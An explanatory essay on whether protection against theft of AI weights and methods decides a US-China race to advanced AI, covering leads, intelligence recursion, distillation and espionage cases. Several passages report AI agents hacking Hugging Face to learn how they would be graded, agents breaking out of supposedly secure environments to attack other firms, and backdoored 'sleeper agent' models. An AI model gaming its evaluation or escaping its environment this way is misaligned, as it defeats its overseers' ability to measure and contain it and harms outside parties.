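# Does a winner-takes-all race to advanced AI make security decisive?

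## The argument that security decides the race

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. People in those companies and in the American government often speak of this work as a race. Some of them believe that whoever first builds AI far beyond human ability will gain an advantage that latecomers cannot undo, so that finishing second is worth almost nothing. People who believe this often also argue that protection against theft decides who wins, because a rival could steal the winning system.

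### Who is racing, and what a thief could take

Two contests overlap. In one, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and Google compete with each other. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes a post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

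The other contest is between the United States and China. In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Days earlier he had told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", with no change to the legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. An American official who talks about the super intelligence race may therefore mean AI in general. The argument about security depends on the older, narrower meaning of superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

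Chinese developers are close behind. Cain (2026) reports in *China has subverted the AI race* that Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and that evaluators placed it third on a leading index of capability, behind two American systems. It is less clear that Chinese companies think they are pursuing the same goal. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that one of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", but has the impression that Chinese AI companies expect AI to match human ability and do not yet expect it to go far beyond that. After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, Trump also said that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI.

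An AI model can be stolen by copying the file that holds its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Training runs enormous quantities of text and other data through thousands of chips while software gradually adjusts the weights until the model does its tasks well. Anyone who copies the file can run the model, given enough chips of the right kind, without having paid for the training. The most valuable file is often for a model the public has never used. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, identifies AI companies' internal models as the real target, especially those that help with AI research.

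Thieves may also want algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. These can leave a company in documents, in code or in people's heads. OpenAI stored most of its code in one shared repository, where anyone with access could read the technical details of many projects, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI responded that much of its most sensitive work is kept elsewhere under strict controls, and that the repository does not contain the weights. Conversations can also be valuable to a thief. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room where executives discussed research and strategy. The allegation, set out in the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious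 Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), has not been proven. A developer can also acquire some of another developer's model's abilities without breaking in, by training its own model on the other model's outputs, which is called distillation.

Sabotage sets the victim back without giving the attacker anything new. An attacker might damage a data centre or tamper with a model during training. The Cipher Brief points to experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agents", models that pass their evaluations and misbehave later, and warns that China could use such techniques against AI systems meant for American infrastructure or defence. Some strategists propose using the threat of sabotage as a standing deterrent between states, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

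### Security and safety

In this debate, security means protection against theft and sabotage by people, while safety means preventing accidents and loss of control that start with the AI system itself. People often swap the two words because their meanings are close.

Google's security failed to stop Linwei Ding, one of its software engineers, from copying more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he was negotiating for a senior job at one Chinese technology company and founding another. The pages described the custom chips Google uses to train large models and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Ding told potential investors that he could build a similar supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's. A jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage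 and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

During an evaluation in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation would grade them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) calls this the most prominent of several such incidents. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other firms from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. The Hugging Face incident was an ordinary security breach for Hugging Face but a safety failure for OpenAI, because OpenAI's own software caused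 it and no outsider had broken in. OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), discusses misalignment in training, meaning that the agents had learned to pursue aims their makers did not intend.

A data centre with no connection to the outside world is hard to steal from and hard for a misbehaving model to escape. But a company with perfect security can still build a dangerous system, and a thief can steal a well-behaved model from a careful company and remove its safeguards.

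### The chain of premises

The claim that security decides the race is really four claims in a row:

1. The first to build very powerful AI gains a lasting advantage.
2. A rival can steal that advantage for less than it would cost to build.
3. Protection can stop the theft.
4. Therefore protection is worth nearly any cost.

Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its rival, meaning that the rival, working on its own, would need six months to match what the leader can do today. (This is a realistic gap, since The Cipher Brief cited estimates in 2025 that Chinese AI lagged seven to ten months behind American AI.) If the leader can use those six months to secure a permanent lead, they are worth far more than half a year's extra sales. If the rival can copy the leader's weights over a weekend, it avoids six months of work. And if good security would have prevented the theft, the leader should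 have paid almost any price for it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, gave the argument its best-known form in 2024 in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. His argument depends on the value of finishing first, which he addressed in a companion chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, where he wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* observes that the more powerful someone expects AI to become, the more it matters who has it first.

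Aschenbrenner treated the theft of weights separately from the theft of algorithmic insights. He did not think that stolen weights mattered much in 2024, because GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, would have done little for China without the methods used to build it. He worried about a later time, when a company would have a model that could do AI research on its own. He wrote that "any lead the US had would vanish" if another state stole that model, because the thief could begin an intelligence recursion (fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors) even if it had been far behind the day before.

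He expected the insights to be at risk sooner, because the methods exist before the model that uses them. He estimated that better methods reduce the computing capacity needed for a given result about threefold each year. At that rate, two years' worth of secret methods is equivalent to a computing cluster ten times as large, and four years' worth to one a hundred times as large. He guessed that American limits on chip exports roughly tripled costs for Chinese developers, so a single year's worth of leaked methods would cancel that effect. He forecast that without better security the American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within twelve to twenty-four months, a period that ended in 2026.

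Aschenbrenner was fairly hopeful that protection could work. He argued that only some dozens of people at a company need to know the details of a given breakthrough, and a company can vet and watch that many. Quantitative trading firms keep their edge even though an employee could give away their secrets in an hour's conversation. He thought a foreign intelligence service at full effort would be much harder to stop. He cited an unnamed security expert who thought that China could probably still take the weights after a private crash programme to improve security, if it made this its first priority. He concluded that only a government could organise the defence, with data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, and researchers with security clearances working in sealed rooms. He took some comfort from the fact that China did not yet seem convinced of what the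 winner would gain, and so was not yet trying its hardest.

Aschenbrenner argued that even if strict security slowed American research by 10 percent, a national edge built at 90 percent of full speed would be better than having everything stolen and no edge at all. This comparison assumes total theft without strict security and none with it, so it relies on the strongest versions of the second and third premises. He also thought a narrow lead would not be enough. A lead of one or two years would leave room to make superintelligence safe, while a lead of one or two months would mean a headlong arms race with no such room. He therefore wanted a lead partly to have time for safety, whereas in a pure winner-takes-all race a day's lead would be as good as two years'. He concluded that unless security was fixed, "basically nothing else we do" on either competition or safety would matter.

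*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) starts from the possibility that superintelligence will give "an unmatched strategic advantage to whoever builds and controls it". It says that every American frontier developer has almost certainly been penetrated already, in particular by the Chinese Communist Party.

The most demanding version of the argument appears in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, a December 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong. Its author, Harjas, argues that it makes no sense for America to let its companies push the frontier until they are secure against attack by states. Harjas notes that the companies justify their hurry by the need to stay ahead of China, yet small cybersecurity firms have broken into them in a matter of hours. *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026) describes one such case,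 in which researchers using a Claude model reached OpenAI's internal systems in under 72 hours. Harjas's argument is that a state could surely do the same, and that if it stole a superhuman automated researcher, America would lose its advantage at the worst possible time and have no lead left to "burn on safety and alignment" (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend).

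Aschenbrenner warned of this choice in 2024. He argued that a country that reached the edge of superintelligence with poor security would have to either press on and in effect deliver the technology to China, or wait for better defences and risk its lead. He wanted to avoid the choice by starting on security early, even if that slowed development somewhat. Harjas, starting from the same premises, thinks the choice has arrived and would not proceed until the defences are in place.

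Each step in the argument could fail even if the others hold. The leader's six-month lead may give it no permanent advantage, because the rival builds an equal system half a year later and both carry on. Theft would then do the same kind of damage that industrial espionage has always done. Or the lead may be decisive but hard to steal, because the rival lacks the chips to run what it took or the people who know what to do next. It may also be that a thief could take the whole lead and that no defence a company can afford would keep out a determined state.

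The conclusion can be false even if all three premises are true, because they leave out how much security would slow the leader's research. If a security programme stopped that research for seven months, the leader would lose its lead, since the rival needs only six months to catch up through its own research.

### Three meanings of "decisive"

People who call security decisive may mean that the leader cannot keep its lead without it. This is true if, without security, theft would soon erase the six-month lead. Security would then be decisive in this sense even if many other things, such as chips and electricity, were also necessary.

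Even perfect security would not guarantee that the leader stays ahead. A rival that never steals anything may still catch up by building larger data centres or having a better idea, or because the leader stumbles. Aschenbrenner did not make the bolder claim that security is sufficient. He thought that China might outbuild the United States, and he wanted security as one part of a larger national effort.

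Someone with a budget needs to know whether security is the best use of the next dollar or the next month. Security can be necessary without being the best use of either. A house needs a roof, but a family that has one may do better to spend its next thousand dollars on the boiler. Weak defences don't prove that more security work is the best choice either. If a state could still breach the leader's defences after another month's work, that month may be better spent on research or safety.

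Whether a security programme helps the leader stay ahead can depend on how much of the lead a theft would erase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader is six months ahead and has an even chance of having its work stolen, and that a security programme would cut that chance to one in five but delay the leader by a month. If a theft erases the whole lead, the leader keeps an average of three months without the programme (half of six) and four months with it (four-fifths of five), so the programme helps. If a theft erases only two months, because the rival still has to find chips and learn to use what it stole, the leader keeps an average of five months without the programme and 4.6 with it, so the programme shortens the expected lead by about twelve days.

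## Whether a lead in AI becomes a lasting victory

Discussions of the first premise usually use the term "decisive strategic advantage", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A country or company has this advantage if its technology and other strengths would let it achieve "complete world domination". Wildeford and Delaney write in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that, today, this would require even countries with nuclear weapons to be unable to put up significant resistance.

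Many people who talk about winning the AI race seem to mean something smaller or vaguer than the prize Bostrom describes. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the policy group Silverado Policy Accelerator, predicted at a congressional hearing that whoever has the best models and infrastructure will probably win "the 21st century", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Anthropic warns that if China catches up, authoritarian governments could shape the rules for AI and use the best models for repression. These would be serious losses, but a country that loses influence over the rules may regain it later. The claim that security is worth nearly any sacrifice holds only if the prize is much closer to Bostrom's.

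### How automated research could stretch a lead

If an intelligence recursion begins, a six-month lead in AI could amount to years of progress at today's pace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Running 10,000 copies of it would be equivalent to having a million researchers work around the clock. They point out that even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

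Suppose the leader in the running example starts a recursion today. Its rival is six months behind, so it cannot start one until then. If the leader's research runs ten times faster, it will have made five years of ordinary progress in those six months. Five years is the gap between OpenAI's releases of GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-5 in 2025.

The rival then starts its own recursion, also at ten times the old speed, and covers those five years of progress in six months. The lead in time is still six months, but the gap in ability is now ten times larger and stays that size for as long as both sides run at the same speed. On these assumptions, recursion gives the leader a period of great superiority. To make its position permanent, the leader has to use that period to do something the rival cannot later undo.

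The gap could keep growing if each generation of AI is better at research than the last, so that research keeps accelerating. It could also shrink, because discoveries tend to get harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first step forward takes one year of research at the old speed, and each later step takes twice as much as the one before. In six months at ten times the old speed, the leader does five years' worth of research and advances two and a half steps. Six months later, the rival has also advanced two and a half steps, but the leader has reached only about 3.4. The gap has fallen from two and a half steps to less than one. The case for a lasting lead depends heavily on which effect would be stronger, and nobody knows which would be.

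Compute is another limit. A million artificial researchers need chips to run on, and more chips to test their ideas. This is one reason to expect a speed-up far smaller than the number of researchers would suggest. But a shortage of chips doesn't necessarily help the rival. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, Dan Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate, cited an estimate that Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. (Chinese developers also use foreign chips, so they have more to work with than Huawei's output.)

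With fewer chips, the rival's recursion may run more slowly. If it achieves only a fourfold speed-up, it needs fifteen months to cover the leader's five years of progress. Meanwhile the leader, still running at ten times the old speed, adds another twelve and a half years of progress. The lead then grows in time, from six months to fifteen, as well as in ability. A large advantage in chips may therefore do more to make a lead last than the six-month head start does.

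Whether a lead lasts also depends on how long a recursion takes to produce superintelligence. David Abecassis, a critic of the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*, has argued that it could take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections run from months to years. A rival six months behind would be too late if the recursion took three weeks, but if it took two years, the rival would start its own when the leader was only a quarter of the way through.

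All of this assumes that the leader stays in control of what it builds. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that losing control is "highly likely and the default" if people start a recursion at full speed with today's safeguards. A careful leader would stop to check its systems, which would shorten its head start. If the checks take three months of a six-month head start, the leader is two and a half years of ordinary progress ahead when the rival starts, instead of five.

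### Weapons and surviving nuclear forces

A leader with a temporary advantage might make it permanent by building weapons its rivals cannot counter. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of success. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in many situations, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure all at once, but nuclear deterrence would still hold. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome nuclear deterrence too, which would leave its rivals at its mercy. Only a strategic monopoly clearly meets Bostrom's definition.

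Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects some of the other's weapons to survive a first strike, since submarines are hard to find and truck-mounted launchers keep moving. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could make the ocean "transparent", locate the mobile launchers, or make missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. They add that superintelligence would speed up all future military research. Hendrycks and Khoja put more weight on this general speedup than on any particular weapon.

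Wildeford and Delaney think that adversaries could probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to keep a credible threat of retaliation, even without leading in AI. Removing that threat would be difficult, because the leader would have to find nearly every submarine and launcher or be able to intercept their missiles. It would also have to be confident of success before acting, since a few missed warheads could destroy several cities. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves mention the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Cold War programme to shoot down incoming missiles, which never produced an impenetrable shield despite heavy spending.

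There is also a difference between designing a weapon and having enough of them. Five years of extra research might yield an excellent interceptor, but the leader would still have to manufacture thousands of them and put them in place, and factories don't speed up tenfold because the research did. Ocean sensors have the same problem. A cyberattack on a rival's command systems needs much less manufacturing, so it looks like the most plausible way to turn a lead of months into a military victory. It would also be very hard to test in advance against the real target. (The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not turn that monopoly into lasting control.)

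Subnuclear dominance seems easier to achieve and would be very valuable. But a nuclear-armed rival could survive it, keep working on its own AI and later develop comparable weapons.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also come to dominate the world without attacking anyone, by growing faster than the rest. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an openly speculative essay, describes how this could happen. When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay fixed, so the American economy would remain about eight times the size of Britain's.

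This could change once AI and robots can do most work. A country could then turn its output into more workers by building them, and a larger economy might grow at a faster rate than a smaller one. Forethought uses this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time, and k is a constant. The economy's growth rate is k times its current size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If one country's economy starts at size 2 and another's at size 1, the larger is three times the size of the smaller when kt reaches 0.25, six times at 0.4, and about fifty times at 0.49. At 0.5 the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, which is impossible, so the formula can only describe a limited period. Forethought also notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

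Trade could help other countries overtake a leader in AI, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the countries that produce the rest could trade with each other and outgrow it. To win alone, the United States would need to produce more than half. Forethought thinks this is plausible, and estimates that the US share would reach about 70 percent if the country gained ground the way Britain did during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

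Forethought finds imitation the most convincing objection. Latecomers can copy what the leader had to discover. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that improved its answers by spending longer on them, the announcement alone made similar systems much easier for others to build. Competitors can train on the outputs of any model a company sells and take apart any robot or chip they can buy. Much of the world's physical capital is also outside the United States. If American AI teaches German workers to build better robots in German factories, the new robots will be in Germany, and American companies will compete to sell that help.

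A government that wanted to outgrow the world would therefore have to stop its own companies from selling much of what they make. Forethought thinks this would take a large and well-coordinated effort, perhaps by the United States and its allies against authoritarian countries, or by a small group that had seized power. It thinks a single company is less likely to outgrow the world, but still finds this "strikingly plausible". On this route, theft is only one of many ways the technology could spread, because a company that guarded its weights perfectly could still spread the technology by selling it.

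A country that leads in developing AI may also be slow to adopt it. The Next Web (2026) reported that the United States ranked 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28.3 percent, compared with 61 percent in Singapore. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the models' abilities. If they are right, a country that uses last year's models widely could grow faster than one that barely uses the newest. Slow adoption would hinder a recursion much less, though, because an AI company can use its own new model for research the day it is ready.

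### The commercial prize

Evidence about the AI market doesn't settle whether AI offers a decisive strategic prize, though people often treat it as if it does. The prize could exist even in a crowded market, and one company could dominate sales without gaining any power over other countries.

The AI market in late 2026 does not appear to have a single winner. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell frontier models, and several Chinese developers are some months behind. According to Stanford University's AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), American and Chinese models "have traded the lead multiple times since early 2025". Many of the developers behind the frontier publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

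In testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Lohn (2026) said cheap Chinese open models are undercutting American AI services. Even some large American companies use these models, because they can run them on their own servers without sending sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Falling prices make it even harder for a leader to hold the market. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a test has been falling about thirteenfold a year. In one especially fast case, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than eighteen months later.

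If the cost of a given level of ability falls thirteenfold a year, it falls by a factor of about 3.6 in six months. A rival six months behind may therefore be able to match the leader's current model at little more than a quarter of what that ability costs today. The leader can charge extra for being first for only a few months before it needs a better model to sell. Some customers won't pay for the better model, because last year's ability is enough for their work and now costs about a thirteenth of what it did.

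Unlike those customers, a government that fears an attack cares about the best system anyone has today, including any that a company has built but not released.

### How large the American lead is

Most recent estimates put the United States six to nine months ahead of China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, said in October 2026 that the lead was about six months (The Harvard Crimson, *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, 2026). Volz and Metz (2026) report in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* that Western experts generally give the same figure. Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency, estimates six to nine months.

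Epoch AI's published method for measuring the gap between American and Chinese models combines many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, it calculates how long ago the best American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. For example, a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024, fourteen months after GPT-4's release. That fourteen-month gap was the largest. The smallest was four months, and the average up to the end of 2025 was seven.

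The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gave Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, a score of 145.3, with a range from 139.8 to 153.2. The top of that range is almost level with the 154.0 scored by Gemini 3 Pro, the best American model in the data. Tests can also overstate a model's ability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, yet independent evaluators still ranked Kimi K3 lower overall.

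Epoch AI's seven-month figure measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, but the lead that matters for theft is how long the follower would need to catch up by its own work. Chinese developers have caught up partly by imitating American methods, so without imitation they might be more than seven months behind. The figure also covers only models that evaluators can test, and American companies have stronger unreleased models.

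Reports that the AI gap between the US and China has nearly vanished usually measure it in points instead of months. Rogelberg (2026) wrote in April that China had nearly closed the gap in Arena scores, which are based on people's choices between two models' answers. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. A small difference in scores can represent months of work. In 2026, a four-month lag between open and closed models corresponded to eight points on Epoch AI's index, where the best models of late 2025 scored around 150. Lennart Heim, who studies AI policy, told TIME that the best metrics are not available.

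The gap could also widen. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that limits on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in October 2026 that the American government could double the lead by the end of 2027 with powers it already has. If the lead grew from six months to twelve, the leader in the running example would make ten years of ordinary progress before its rival could start a recursion.

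### Whether a few months would be enough

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a lead of this size would be decisive. Besides the point about nuclear forces, they argue that AI may never make a sudden jump. From 2022 to 2025, AI abilities advanced at a "digestible pace" and the United States stayed about six months ahead of China. They also think China could very probably steal a model if it wanted to, which would keep it competitive even if its own industry fell behind.

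If theft is what prevents a decisive lead, better security would make one more likely. Anyone who doubts a decisive lead solely because of theft therefore still has to accept that security could matter enormously.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would break the pattern of recent years, because a country that automated AI research could reach superintelligence while its rivals were still catching up to where it started. They cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help make smarter AI. An unsigned comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article explains more precisely that when progress speeds up, a small gap in time can become a large gap in ability.

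The arithmetic supports that comment, but it doesn't show that a large gap in ability lasts, or that the leader can turn it into control over a country with nuclear weapons. Part of Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is that states cannot base their security on the hope that automated research will achieve little. That caution is a good reason for a government to prepare for a decisive lead, but it is not evidence that one is likely. Wildeford and Delaney do offer evidence, but it is limited because it comes from years in which people still did the research.

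Forecasters disagree about how soon that will change. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The contributing forecasters all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

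The researcher Ege Erdil expects advanced AI to take longer. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence.

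These dates matter because a lead counts only if it still exists when a recursion starts. Today's gap of six to nine months is a fair guide to the lead in 2027 but a poor one to the lead in 2040, when a secret stolen this year will probably be worthless. But even Erdil's 20 percent is a high chance of something that could decide the balance of power within a few years, so a government could reasonably spend heavily on security.

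### What Chinese leaders think they are racing for

American policy comes close to assuming that the winner of the AI race takes all. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan declared that America was in a race for "global dominance" (Wilson Center, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, 2026). Volz and Metz cite foreign policy analysts who say the United States and China both see the race as decisive for military, technological and economic power.

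Kyle Chan, a China specialist, said in written testimony to a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. He said they are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. One target is for AI to reach 70 percent penetration in key industrial sectors by 2027, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. Lohn told the commission that it would be a mistake to assume China shares America's fixation on frontier AI. China's internet controls block American AI services, and the American companies also refuse to offer them in China.

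Brookings, a Washington think tank, reports that Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Brookings concludes that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and the race to AGI mattered, but that China is mostly running other races.

Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about AGI, and Zhipu wants a model that trains itself. But their behaviour suggests they don't believe the first to build AGI wins everything, since a company that believed this would be unlikely to give its technology to rivals. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* describes how Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3 for anyone to download within two weeks of announcing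 it.

But giving models away also makes sense for a company that is behind, because it wins users who might otherwise pay an American competitor. Such a company might stop doing so once it took the lead. The shortage of chips also makes it hard to tell what Chinese leaders believe, because a government that cannot get enough chips to compete at the frontier has good reason to emphasise other goals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the country's different approach both to constraints on its industry and to government policy. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the first superintelligence would decide everything, they could almost immediately order their intelligence services to concentrate on stealing American models, though they could not quickly build the chip factories they lack.

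## How much of a lead a thief can take

If Chinese intelligence services did concentrate on American AI companies, their gain would depend on what they took. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by distilling models, stealing weights or copying secret methods. A rival can also hire the people who know the methods. Of these, only stealing weights works overnight, and even then the thief would lack some of what the American company has.

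### Stolen weights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, points out that a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model, train it further for its own purposes and profit from it without doing any research. In the running example, the rival copies the leader's weights on Saturday, and by Monday its best model is as good as the leader's.

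A rival that steals a model's weights gets only one finished model, while the leader is already building the next. The stolen file contains no instructions for building that next model. The thief can learn some of the leader's methods from the weights, but they don't include the training data, the training software, or any record of what the leader tried and abandoned. An ordinary model's weights also lose value quickly. If the cost of a given level of ability keeps falling thirteenfold a year, the thief could buy the same ability a year later for about a thirteenth of the price.

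A model that can do AI research is worth much more, because the thief can use it to develop its successor. Aschenbrenner was worried about this kind of theft. But the thief still needs chips to run the model. If the leader runs 10,000 copies and the thief has a ninth as many chips, the thief can run about 1,100.

### Stolen methods

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some algorithmic insights are worth more than any single model, because a thief can use them in every model it builds afterwards. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A developer that stole this method before its inventors published it would have gained no new model, but it could have made all its later models more useful.

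RAND's report estimates that from 2012 to 2023, better methods as a whole halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, which is close to Aschenbrenner's estimate of a threefold gain each year. RAND's estimate covers a period that ended before companies began selling models that reason at length and before AI did much of the research, so today's rate could be quite different. Epoch AI's thirteenfold figure is newer, but it measures the cost of using a model rather than training one.

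At RAND's rate, a lead of M months in methods reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2^(M/8). For a six-month lead the factor is about 1.7, so a rival that stole every method the leader had discovered in that time could get the same results with about 60 percent of the compute. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, which would need to steal about 25 months' worth of methods to make up the difference. Parrack puts the gap between a leading American company and a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to one, which would take between 14 and 15 months' worth of methods to offset.

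Averages like these can mislead, because a single breakthrough may be worth more than a year of small improvements. It may also be easy to steal. Participants in a RAND workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. But some breakthroughs save more compute for developers who have more of it, so a thief with few chips would gain less from such an idea than its owner did. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the transformer as an example.

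Using a stolen method also takes time. Epoch AI notes that a developer who instantly knew how to copy a competitor's innovation would still have to train a new model, which might take three months. In the running example, the rival would then reach the level the leader had on the day of the theft, but the leader would have made three more months of progress. The theft would halve the lead if the rival had enough chips, data and skilled engineers to use what it stole.

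The advantage from stealing a method lasts until someone finds a better one or the rival would have worked out the same one anyway. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say this can take weeks to years. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. Someone who had stolen the method on release day would have gained at most seven months on that team.

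### Distillation through ordinary access

A developer can distil a stronger model as an ordinary customer by sending it many carefully chosen requests. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how a developer can also trick the stronger model into revealing its step-by-step reasoning, have it remove errors from training data, or have it grade the weaker model's attempts at difficult problems.

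In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) of doing this on an industrial scale. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The companies allegedly used resellers called "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers to save money.

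The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, and claim that it makes developing a frontier model significantly faster and cheaper. They say, for example, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Some details are hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after DeepSeek first released R1. (DeepSeek kept updating both of its models, which may explain this.)

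China rejected the accusations the next day. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to Chan's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. It defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

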